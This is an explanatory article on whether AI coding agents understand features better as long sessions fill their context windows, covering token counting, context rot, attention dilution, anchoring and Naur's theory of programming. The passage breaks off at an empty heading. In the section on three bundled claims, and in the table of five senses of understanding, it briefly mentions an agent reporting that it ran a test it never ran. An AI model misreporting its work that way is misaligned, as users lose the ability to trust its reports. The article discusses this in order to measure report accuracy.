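# Long Coding Sessions and Whether AI Agents Come to Understand Their Own Work

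## Long coding sessions and the claim that agents come to understand their work

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again when something breaks, mostly without a person stepping in. Widely used examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and GitHub Copilot. A developer can give an agent a feature to build in the morning and get the result in the afternoon. By then the agent may have read several hundred thousand tokens of code, test output and its own earlier reasoning. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words.

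Some developers conclude from that quantity that the agent must by now understand the feature better than the person responsible for it. Others report that agents get worse as a session gets longer. Both groups can cite Anthropic, which advertises its Claude Fable 5 model as staying focused across millions of tokens but warns in its user guide, *Using Claude Code* (2026), of "context rot", a fall in performance as the input grows.

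### How a session fills up

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any information it needs at call 50 must be in the text it receives at call 50. This constraint shapes the whole design of Ark, a deliberately small agent that Valente (2026) built to explain how these programs work in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles the text for each call and runs the model's tools. Its core is simple, and Ark's main loop takes 18 lines of code.

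*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop in a commercial product. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model answers with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to open a file. If it answers with a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the end of the text, and sends all of it back to the model. The loop repeats until the model answers with a message. This message is the work report, in which the agent tells the user what it did and whether it worked.

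Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing login test. On the first call, the model outputs a command to run the test. The input to the second call includes the error output, and the model outputs a command to open the file named in the error. The third call includes both the error and the file, and the model outputs a proposed edit. By the tenth call the test may be passing, but the input still contains the original error message and the old version of the file. The model's input is therefore a history of the work rather than the repository state, meaning the code and files as they stand now.

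Keeping every result is a design choice. It saves the model from reopening files, and it saves money because each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can reuse its earlier computation. Ark's harness instead resends only the four most recent steps, with a short list of the files read and the searches made.

The context window is everything the model can process when it produces its next output, up to a fixed limit. In late 2026 that limit is about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, for the leading models. All four current Claude models have windows of that size, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer page gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, and the software site AI Toolbox lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 models.

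When a session nears the limit, the harness usually compacts it, replacing the earlier conversation with a summary from which the work continues. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then re-reads up to five of the session's most recently modified files, but restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. How much the agent loses through compaction has to be measured by experiment. The user can also clear the conversation and start a new session with the existing code but no history. A third option is to give part of the work to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window that returns only its result. OpenAI has recently added an experimental Codex feature, described in its model launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that lets the agent keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows, so that it need not repeatedly compress everything into one summary.

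Most sessions use far fewer than a million tokens. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from the first week of June 2026. The median session had three user messages and 15 model calls, and lasted 4.2 minutes. But one session in ten had at least 100 model calls, and one in ten lasted about three hours or longer. Compaction affected only 7.8% of sessions but 44% of all tokens.

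In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at a much smaller sample, 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers, largely in research work. Here too the median session was short, with a single user request. Yet the median Claude call re-read 126,000 tokens of earlier material, and one Claude call in ten re-read 467,000 or more. A long session contributes hundreds of calls and a short one only a dozen or so, so the typical call happens deep inside a long session. The argument about understanding concerns these long sessions.

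The length of a session is a poor guide to any of this. The average session in the same logs stayed open for 8.2 hours, but the model generated text for only 16 minutes and the tools ran for 24 minutes. The agent spent nearly all the remaining time waiting for its user.

In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) use "session" to mean one run of the agent on one request. Their average of 45.6 tool calls per session, for agents running on GitHub's servers, is therefore comparable to the Copilot figure of 7.6 per request, not the Copilot mean of 43.6 per session. The wider sense of the word is more useful for the question of accumulated understanding. In that sense, a session is one continuous conversation between an agent, its tools and a user, whose record stays in the context window until someone clears it or the harness summarises it.

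### What "tokens spent" can mean

"The agent has spent 40 million tokens on this feature" could refer to the tokens now in the context window, the tokens processed over all calls, or the tokens the model generated. These counts can differ by a factor of several hundred in a single session, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the agent has taken in.

If the first call reads b tokens and every call adds a tokens to the conversation, counting both the model's output and the tool result, then call k reads b + (k − 1)a tokens. Suppose b = 15,000, for the instructions, tool descriptions and request, and a = 2,000. This value of a is slightly high, since in the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, steps that enlarged the context added an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex.

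After 200 calls the window holds 15,000 + 200 × 2,000 = 415,000 tokens. The number of tokens processed is the sum of what each call read. For n calls this is nb + a·n(n − 1)/2, which here comes to 3 million plus 39.8 million, or 42.8 million. The model generates far fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues counted 186.9 million output tokens over 357,161 calls, about 520 per call. At that rate, the model in the example would have written around 105,000 tokens of reasoning, commands, code and messages.

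| Count | After 200 calls | After 400 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the window | 415,000 | 815,000 |
| Tokens processed over all calls | 42.8 million | 165.6 million |
| Tokens generated (at 520 per call) | about 105,000 | about 210,000 |

Doubling the length of the session roughly doubles the first and third counts and almost quadruples the second, because the total processed grows with the square of the number of calls. Caching lowers the cost because the provider reuses its computation on the repeated text and charges less for it ($0.20 per million tokens instead of $8 for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*), but it doesn't add any information to the model's input.

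Compaction makes the counts diverge further. If the harness in the example had cut the conversation back to 25,000 tokens after call 100, the session would have ended with 225,000 tokens in the window and 23.8 million processed, not counting the call that writes the summary. The model would still have made 200 calls and written about as much.

Of the three, tokens processed is the worst measure of how much an agent could have learned. The 42.8 million tokens are one text of about 415,000 tokens, read over and over, with the opening instructions read 200 times. Re-reading has some value, because the model reads the old material with a new question at each call. But anything the model worked out about a file at call 60 is available at call 61 only if the model wrote it down. The same caution applies to research, where "input tokens" often means tokens processed. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect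 Coding Agents?* (2026), for example, counts every token the model reads across all turns, including the earlier conversation each time the model re-reads it.

### Three claims packed into one

There is a respectable intuition behind the popular view. The blogger ezyang (2026) compares an agent with a newly hired senior engineer, who doesn't start typing on the first day but reads code and documents, talks to people and takes on small starter tasks. Perhaps, ezyang suggests, a smart model could infer whatever is missing if someone fed it enough tokens about the project's surroundings. That is a conjecture about what context can do. The stronger view that a long session makes the agent the authority on its feature bundles together three claims:

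1. An agent's understanding of a feature grows with the tokens it spends on it.
2. After a long session, that understanding exceeds the human author's.
3. People can therefore rely on the agent's account of the feature.

None of these claims guarantees another, though they are easy to confuse. Imagine a test of 100 questions about one feature. An agent gets 40 right with 50,000 tokens in its window and 70 right with 400,000, so the first claim, that it understands more as the session grows, is true. Whether the second claim is true, that the agent understands the feature better than its author does, depends on the author. Someone who wrote the feature by hand and has maintained it for a year might get 90, which would make the claim false. Someone who described the feature in a paragraph and accepted the agent's code after a quick look might get 30. The claim would then be true, but it was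 already true at 50,000 tokens, so the long session wasn't the reason.

If the agent's scores were reversed, with 70 early on and 60 at the end, the first claim would be false because the extra tokens would have lowered its score. The agent would still beat the author who scored 30.

"Human author" can mean either the person who wrote the code or the person who specified and accepted code that an agent wrote. As more people move into the second group, the second claim can come true without agents improving at all. The developer behind slhck.info describes this shift in a post about working with several agents at once. The developer used to know nearly everything in their projects and no longer does. The post also shows that agent and author are hard to compare on a single scale, because each knows things the other doesn't. Agents find constraints and dead ends during a session that never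 make it into the repository, while only the developer knows the business context and the product's history. This is one person's experience, but the division of knowledge is likely to be common.

The third claim is the easiest to refute because its "therefore" doesn't follow. If an agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the author answers 30, the agent is still wrong on 30, and the author is badly placed to notice which. Relying on the agent requires a low enough error rate on the matter at hand, which outscoring the author doesn't guarantee. An agent may also know the code thoroughly and still write that it ran a test it never ran.

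An agent's account of its work can also be reliable when the agent understands little. If a report consists of a list of changed files and an exact copy of the test output, a user can trust it even when the agent has a poor grasp of the feature and is getting worse. The report's reliability then doesn't depend on the length of the session.

### Five measurable senses of understanding

These claims can be tested without settling the old philosophical argument over whether a language model "really" understands anything. A test needs a set of tasks that someone who understood the feature could do, and a way to mark the results. Five such tasks cover most of what developers seem to mean by understanding: finding a fact in the code, mapping the code's structure, predicting the effect of a change, changing the code successfully, and reporting accurately on one's own work.

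Login-token rotation, a common security feature, can serve as the example. The token is the secret string that keeps a browser logged in, called a "key" here to avoid confusion with language-model tokens. Each time a browser uses its key to renew a login, the server sends back a new key and retires the old one. If a retired key is used again, the server treats it as stolen and logs the user out on every device. However, the server still accepts the old key for ten seconds after the swap, because two open tabs may send it at almost the same moment.

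| Sense of understanding | Test question or task | How to mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact in the code | For how long does the server accept a retired key, and which file sets that time? | Look in the file |
| Mapping its structure | Which functions can retire a key, and which parts of the program call them? | Compare with a map of calls extracted from the code |
| Predicting the effect of a change | If the ten seconds became zero, what would happen to a user with two tabs open? | Make the change and run it |
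| Changing it successfully | Let a user log out one lost phone and stay logged in elsewhere. | Run hidden tests, which the agent cannot see |
| Reporting truly on one's own work | Did you run a test in which two tabs send the same key at once, and did it pass? | Check the trajectory, the full log of the run |

An agent could find the number ten with a single text search and still miss the answer to the third question, which is that the second tab would send a retired key and the server would log the user out everywhere. To work out that answer, the agent has to connect the time limit with the theft rule, and the two may be in different files.

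Valente gives two examples of an agent understanding its work in one sense but not in another. Ark, running on the model gpt-5.4-mini, attempted ten maintenance tasks on a toy shop application and completed eight. In one failure, it was asked to rename a function and changed the definition and the visible test, but missed some of the places that used the old name. It had found the function but had an incomplete map of what depended on it. In the other, it made a program reject invalid orders in the cases that the visible tests covered, but a customer record with no ID still produced the wrong kind of error. Both times the visible tests passed and the hidden ones failed, so an agent could have accurately reported "all the tests I can see pass" even though the code was broken. Ten tasks with one attempt each cannot show how often this happens, and Ark's short history may have contributed, but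 the cases show that a good result in one sense is weak evidence for another.

The five senses cover how the feature works and what the agent did to it, but not whether the feature is right for the product. Logging someone out on every device might be sensible for a bank but infuriating for a recipe site's users, and the reason for the choice may not appear anywhere in the code or the conversation.

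The five tasks also differ in how much they depend on the session. An agent in a fresh session can attempt the first four by reading the repository, so it is unclear whether 400,000 tokens of history give an agent any advantage on those tasks over a new agent that opens the right files. The fifth task requires the history, because the repository does not normally record which tests the agent ran or which approaches it abandoned.

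## Theory: why more tokens could deepen or damage an agent's understanding

The claim that an agent's understanding of a feature grows with the tokens it spends has a simple argument behind it, with three premises:

- Understanding a feature depends on information about its code, its requirements and the attempts that failed.
- A long session puts more of this information into the context window.
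- The model can use what is in the window.

These premises are mostly harmless in a short session, but the claim is about long sessions, so they must hold at the 400,000th token as well as the 20,000th.

### Evidence that a newcomer lacks

Suppose that, in the login-key example, users with two open tabs keep getting logged out, and the agent first tries accepting a retired key for sixty seconds instead of ten. A test that simulates a stolen key then fails, so the agent restores the old number. The repository now looks the same as before. Another programmer reading the code could still think sixty seconds was worth trying, but the agent has both the attempt and the failure in its context window. The best reason to expect a long session to help is that test results and failed attempts are evidence about the feature, and the code often doesn't record them.

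Agents gather a lot of this evidence before they change anything. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined 500 runs in which the model Qwen3-coder tried to fix real bugs. In the 476 runs that edited the project's source code, the median first edit came 60% of the way through the agent's actions. Before that, the agent mostly ran commands, read files and tried to reproduce the bug. The researchers then interrupted agents at the first edit, gave the transcript to a second model, and had it write a repair plan for the agent to follow. This improved the success rate by 16.8% in one setup, but the planner there was a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gain may be due as much to the planner's ability as to the transcript. The effect of timing is more informative, because when the interruption came earlier, the planner had too little of the investigation to base a plan on.

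Patel and colleagues also restarted failed runs from a point before the first edit, keeping the earlier conversation. The agents needed 33–41% fewer tokens than when they started from scratch. That saving made the conversation worth keeping, although it doesn't show that the agents understood their work better.

A longer session generally gives an agent more information, but the token count soon grows faster than the information does. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien et al., 2026) found that 834 of 3,207 file reads by Claude Sonnet 4, or 26%, were of files the agent had already read. Each repeat added another full copy to the context window. Some kinds of information hardly accumulate. Test output from two hundred calls can establish how the program behaves, but the requirements come mainly from the user, who may have typed one paragraph at the start.

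### Learning without changing the weights

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, hold everything it knows before a session begins, and they don't change while it works. As Burke (2026) points out in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, whatever the model learns about the feature during a session is therefore in the text that goes back into the context window. That knowledge is lost when the user clears the conversation.

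A model whose weights are fixed can still pick up a new pattern from its input alone, which researchers call in-context learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that, for the basic building block of these models, processing an input with some context is mathematically equivalent to processing it without the context but with slightly and temporarily altered weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) compared giving models the same information in the context window and through further training. With some exceptions, the models generalised more flexibly from the window. Fixed weights therefore limit how long an agent's learning lasts, but they are a poor argument that it learns nothing.

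A better objection is that a model can take in a pattern and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed models a long sequence that moved from each word to a neighbouring one. The open-weight models' internal representations of the words came to mirror the grid, but these representations were largely "inert". When the researchers gave examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down", and had the models apply it to a new word, most did badly. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Yet when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, the two Gemini models reached the top of the scale.

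Those models are more than a year old and the puzzle is artificial, so the failure rates probably don't apply to a current coding agent. But a current agent may still find a stated structure easier to use than an implied one. Suppose four functions can retire a login key, and an agent reads them 100 tool calls apart. Its context window then contains the structure only in pieces. If the agent has also written "these four functions can retire a key", the structure is much easier to use. Two sessions of equal length could differ a good deal in how much of this structure the agent has written down.

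### Attention spread over more tokens

Even when a model can use what it reads, more tokens could do harm because of how it weighs them. At each step, an attention head, one small component of the model, scores every token in the window for relevance. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Since the total is fixed, every additional token takes a little weight from the others.

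As a toy example, suppose one relevant token has a score of 10 and N irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. The relevant token's weight is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + N), where e¹⁰ is about 22,026. Its weight falls from 0.52 when N = 20,000 to 0.05 when N = 400,000, although the token is just as relevant.

A modestly higher score would fix this. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a token must outscore the rest by about the natural logarithm of the number of tokens to hold half the weight, which is 9.9 for 20,000 tokens and 12.9 for 400,000. But Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that scores in a standard model have upper and lower limits, so the gap can't keep growing and, with enough tokens, every weight must shrink towards zero.

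"Enough" may be a very large number. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two small Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model, with a maximum of 14.8, and 5.8 in the larger, with a maximum of 32.7. Putting some of these values into the toy gives the following weights.

| Score of the relevant token | Weight among 20,000 others | Weight among 400,000 others |
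|---|---|---|
| 5.7 (average gap, smaller Gemma) | 0.015 | 0.0007 |
| 10 (the toy case) | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 12.9 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 14.8 (widest gap, smaller Gemma) | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Real models do better than the toy, partly because they have many heads in many layers, and one sharp head can pass on information that the blurred ones lose. A relevant passage is also rarely a single token. If 50 tokens score 10, together they hold 73% of the weight even among 400,000 others. Training on long inputs can teach a model to produce wider gaps between scores. Designers can also sharpen the scores as the input grows, which Veličković and colleagues propose as a partial fix, or replace softmax altogether. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so that the relevant ones keep their share at any length. The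 toy explains why length could hurt, but how much it hurts a given model has to be measured.

The toy model also assumes that irrelevant tokens look irrelevant, but work on a feature tends to produce many that look relevant, such as similar functions, similar error messages and three versions of one test. If 100 of the original 20,000 tokens score 9, the relevant token's weight drops from 0.52 to about 0.03, a larger drop than adding 380,000 obviously irrelevant tokens causes. If the toy model is roughly right, the content of the context window can matter more than the number of tokens in it.

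### Old files, old errors and early guesses

The most convincing distraction is an outdated copy of the right file, left in the context window from before an edit. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that read a speech-recognition file, changed it, and then based a second, unsuccessful edit on the version it had first read.

They built a harness that keeps one current copy of each file instead. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one set of tasks, the average number of reasoning cycles fell from 45 to 28. The share of tasks solved changed little for all four models, by between −1.2 and +1.4 percentage points. So the old design wasted a lot of work but didn't often stop the agent from solving the task. One likely reason is that a failed edit produces an error message, which prompts the agent to look again. An agent that answers a question from an old copy gets no such warning, and this experiment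 didn't cover that case.

An agent's own mistakes are a different hazard. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model in the first experiment had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

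Agents fail more often on longer tasks partly because they have more chances to make a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself has a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake, even if its accuracy per step stays constant. But the researchers found that the error rate per step also rose. To find out why, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more errors when their history contained more errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so length alone was no longer a problem for them, but they too got worse as the errors in their history increased. This may be because models are trained to continue text, so they continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

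However, Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Coding agents that run on reasoning models may therefore escape the effect in this pure form. But they can't ignore their previous answers so easily, because some of those answers are now in the code.

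Cutting the history also helped the models that didn't reason. That remedy suits a running total, where each turn needs only the latest figure. It can also work in ordinary chat. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that replacing all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left quality unchanged, and that errors in old replies can spread into new ones. However, 36.4% of the user messages in those chats made sense on their own, and requests in the middle of a feature are probably less self-contained. An agent that dropped its history would also lose its record of failed approaches along with its mistakes.

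A single wrong guess early on can steer everything the agent does afterward, a problem called anchoring. Suppose the agent decides at the start that the two-tab logouts come from servers whose clocks disagree. It then reads, tests and patches the time-handling code, and its context window fills with material about clocks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse a stored hypothesis as if it were correct and make local patches instead of rechecking it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that models in such conversations often attempt a full answer too soon and then rely too heavily on their own wrong attempts. Patel and colleagues ran into the same problem when they supplied a repair plan late in a run, because the plan had to overturn changes the agent had already built on.

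In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs by agents working at the command line. Half of them contained the decisive error by step 7, were past recovery by about step 12, and showed no outward sign of trouble until around step 16. The annotators identified these errors in hindsight and counted an error as decisive only if it led to the failure, so the figures can't establish that early errors are harder to fix than late ones. They do suggest that the misunderstanding often begins early and that a long session gives the agent more time to build on it.

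### Naur's theory of a program

So far "understanding" has meant having the right information and using it, but the computer scientist Peter Naur thought it involved more. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Naur argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone with a theory can do a thing intelligently and can also explain it and answer questions about it.

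A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world, justify why the part is as it is, and modify the program in a way that fits its design. For the login feature, that means knowing that the ten seconds exist because people open two tabs, justifying the choice of ten over sixty, and seeing how to log out one lost phone without adding a second login system.

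Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group that wanted to extend it received the annotated code, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice. In several major cases, the second group still proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, and ignored facilities that the documents discussed at length. The original programmers saw the problem instantly. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's guidance, and after about ten years shapeless additions had made the original structure useless.

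Naur concluded that newcomers need to work closely with people who already have the theory, and that rebuilding it from documents alone is "strictly impossible". A couple of cases from experience, with no controlled comparison, are weak support for so strong a claim. Still, the compiler case counts against the idea that enough text must produce understanding.

In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that agents build theories of the code they work on, and that people can watch this happen in their logs, which are full of hypotheses about how the system works and attempts to confirm or refute them. When Goedecke races several agents to debug something, the agents sometimes win, which is hard to explain if they have no theory of the code. He allows that they might succeed with only local theories, or with close matches from their training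 data.

Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, replies that a model only appears to have a theory, because theories come from doing the work and models merely take in the text it leaves behind. Dave quotes Ryle's comparison with a farmer, for whom digging a path is a different activity from strolling along it afterwards. This is a fair point about training, but it is weaker against a coding agent, which runs the tests and hits the dead ends itself, and whose session log records much of that work.

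Naur also held that rules cannot express a theory, because having a theory depends on noticing similarities that, like those between faces or tunes, nobody can reduce to criteria. Computers now recognise faces and tunes without anyone having written down the criteria. His argument is therefore still a reason to doubt that documents can convey a theory, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a machine can have one.

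The harder problem for the view that agents come to understand their work is that the model's weights are fixed. A human programmer remembers yesterday's work, but at call 201 the model has only the record of the first 200 calls, which it reads as a document. If documents can't convey a theory, the agent can't hold one from one call to the next. Burke draws that conclusion from Naur's view, and says the programmer alone has to build and carry the theory. Anyone who thinks a session accumulates a theory must therefore say that some documents can convey one, at least to a reader that can take in 400,000 tokens at once. That claim isn't absurd, since Naur mentions no complete log of every failed attempt among the design documents his second compiler group had.

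*Knowledge as Code* (2026) goes further and reverses Naur's position. It argues that because agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where people and machines can inspect and run it. If so, a good repository already contains most of what a long session would add.

### Resumed against fresh

These accounts imply different outcomes when two agents attempt the next change to a feature, one in a resumed session and the other in a fresh session on the same code.

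| Account | Prediction | Where the difference should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| The session accumulates evidence | Resumed does better | Tasks that depend on dead ends or on reasons missing from the code |
| Attention spreads too thin | Fresh does better, increasingly so as the old session grows | Details that appeared once, long ago |
| Old file copies mislead | Fresh does better | Files the agent has edited many times |
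| Errors breed errors | Fresh does better after a session full of mistakes | Models that answer without reasoning first |
| Anchoring | Fresh does better if the early guess was wrong, resumed if it was right | Bugs with a misleading first explanation |
| The session record carries a theory | Resumed does better | Changes that must fit the existing design |
| Only people hold the theory (Naur) | Both fall short of a human who has it | Explaining and justifying the design |
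| The code holds the theory (*Knowledge as Code*) | Little difference | None, if the code is good |

If an old session and a fresh one performed equally well, the result would be hard to interpret, because the benefit of the evidence and the harm from the clutter could cancel out. A fresh session also inherits any mistaken code from the old one, even though it loses the conversation that produced it. The most useful comparisons would therefore vary what the old session contained, for instance by comparing two sessions of the same length, one with a correct early guess and one with a wrong one.

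## Experiments on how well agents grasp code as they read more of it

A long session gives an agent both useful evidence and clutter, and simple experiments can separate their effects. Most add text the model doesn't need to a fixed task, which measures only how much the extra length hurts performance. A less common design has agents read through unfamiliar code and describe it every few steps, which comes closer to measuring how much the reading helps.

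### The cost of length

An early finding, as Zheng and colleagues summarise it, was that models often underuse information in the middle of a long prompt. This became known as "lost in the middle". It would be a problem for a coding agent, since the middle of a long session holds most of the work.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the source of the term "context rot", tested 18 models from mid-2025 and earlier, including Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma works on retrieval software, which selects what a model reads, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but it released the code for repeating the tests. In most of the tests, the model had to answer a question using one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long stretch of other text. The needle and question stayed the same across eight lengths of surrounding text and eleven needle positions.

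Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question had less wording in common with the needle, the passage that answered it. Near misses, which resembled the needle but didn't answer the question, lowered performance further. For a question about writing advice from a college classmate, one near miss was advice from a college professor. Code often has similar near misses. A login feature may have half a dozen time limits, all in seconds, with only one that governs retired keys.

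Chroma found no advantage for any needle position, so "lost in the middle" may not hold for every model or task. *P6* (2025), an annotated talk by the Chroma researcher Kelly Hong on hamel.dev, reports that no model came first in every test. It also describes a test more like a long session, in which models answered questions about past conversations, once with only the relevant part, about 100 tokens, and once with up to 120,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant conversation. All the Claude models did much better with the short version.

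When a model gives a wrong answer from a long input, it may have missed the relevant passage, or found it and failed to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested these two steps separately. They put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, with essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, did so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems in inputs of 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the problems was still 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

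The larger commercial models of the time lost much less on code. Du and colleagues tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with 30,000 blank-space tokens inserted between the description of each function and the instruction to write it. GPT-4o's score fell by 3.1 percentage points (about five problems), Claude 3.5's by 4.8 (about eight) and Gemini's by 1.8 (about three). Gemini's score fell more, by 11 points, with only 7,500 blank-space tokens, so some of this is probably noise.

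In another version, Du and colleagues blocked the model from attending to the filler, and performance still dropped. Diluted attention can't explain this drop, because the filler received no attention. Only the distance between the facts and the question had changed. As a remedy, they had the model recite the relevant facts and then answer from a new, short prompt containing them. This raised GPT-4o's score on a long-context benchmark by up to 4%.

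Agents, unlike the models in these tests, choose what to read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) adapts 15 office tasks so that the instructions stay the same while the data grows. In one task, the agent must collect final exam details from a course website and a mailbox and enter them in a spreadsheet. A program generates the courses, announcements and emails, with a total length set anywhere from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. At each size, each model attempted five versions of every task, making 75 attempts, and a script marked each attempt right or wrong by checking the final state of the files and databases.

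| Data the agent would need to read (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| 32,000 | 84.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 64,000 | 65.3% | 52.0% | 36.0% |
| 128,000 | 34.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| 256,000 | 14.7% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Context rot is only one cause of these steep declines. Opus 4.5 had a 200,000-token window, and the harness dropped the oldest text once the input exceeded it, so the last figure in the Opus column partly reflects missing text. Gemini 3 Flash gives cleaner evidence of context rot because its window held about a million tokens.

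The tasks can also become harder as the data grows, because a longer list of exams gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. Under all-or-nothing marking, a single mistake fails the whole attempt.

The agents' behaviour suggests that some failures also came from reading too little, although the usual worry about long sessions is that agents read too much. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most models stopped increasing their number of tool calls even though there was much more to read, and models that retrieved more tool output tended to do better.

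### Where the models of late 2026 stand

The commercial models in these studies have all had several successors, and the simplest form of the problem has nearly disappeared. One common test hides eight similar requests in a very long conversation and asks the model for the answer to one of them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to one million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The blogger Willison suggested that OpenAI may have "vanquished" a long-standing challenge.

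Progress on this test has been fast. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, a secondary source, lists earlier models' scores at a million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about a year before Astra, scored 18.5%, its successor Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.9%. Anyone who formed an opinion about long sessions with one of those models has good reason to recheck it.

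OpenAI's table has no scores for Claude or Gemini models on this test. The only long-context test in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is ProgramBench, so the card has no needle score to compare with Astra's.

Finding a passage is also the easiest of the five senses of understanding. The GraphWalks test comes a little closer to mapping the structure of code. It asks the model to trace a long list of links between items with meaningless names. When asked to work outward from one item step by step, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to an Anthropic system card cited by Agentpedia. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1.

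As Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks input is also a bigger network to search, so the drop from 91.1 to 79.4 reflects both length and difficulty. Comparing tasks at the same length avoids that problem. With its context window full at a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 when it had to find the items that link directly to a given one, 18 points more than when it had to trace links outward. In a codebase, that is roughly the difference between listing the functions that call a given function and following a change through everything it affects.

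### Long inputs made of code

Tests on code should be the most relevant, but the available ones are harder to interpret. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems from open-source projects with tests that check each repair. The models were given 64,000 tokens of code, including every file the repair needed, and had to produce the repair in a single answer. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B fixed 7% of the bugs, and GPT-5-nano fixed none. Many of the proposed repairs had wrong line numbers or referred to files that didn't exist.

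GPT-5-nano did far better as an agent, fixing 31% of 100 bugs from the same collection in conversations that mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. Raju and colleagues conclude that the agent succeeded because it split the work into short steps. That may be right, but the agent could also run commands and see its mistakes, while the single-answer model had to get the patch format right on its first try. Showing that length caused the difference would require testing the same single-answer task with 8,000 tokens of code, which the main comparison does not do.

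Raju and colleagues also cite LongSWE-bench, a similar test from 2025 on which the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed 22% of bugs. Both tests used models that are now old, and GPT-5-nano was very small even when it was new. The scores don't help much in predicting how well Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do with 64,000 tokens of code.

The single-copy harness from Zheng and colleagues provides a better-controlled comparison, because the same models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted the same 573 tasks with and without it. The harness made the final prompt 15–32% shorter but barely changed the share of tasks solved. On tasks of this size, the extra text evidently had little effect on the models' success, though it might matter more in a much longer session.

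### What a fair test needs

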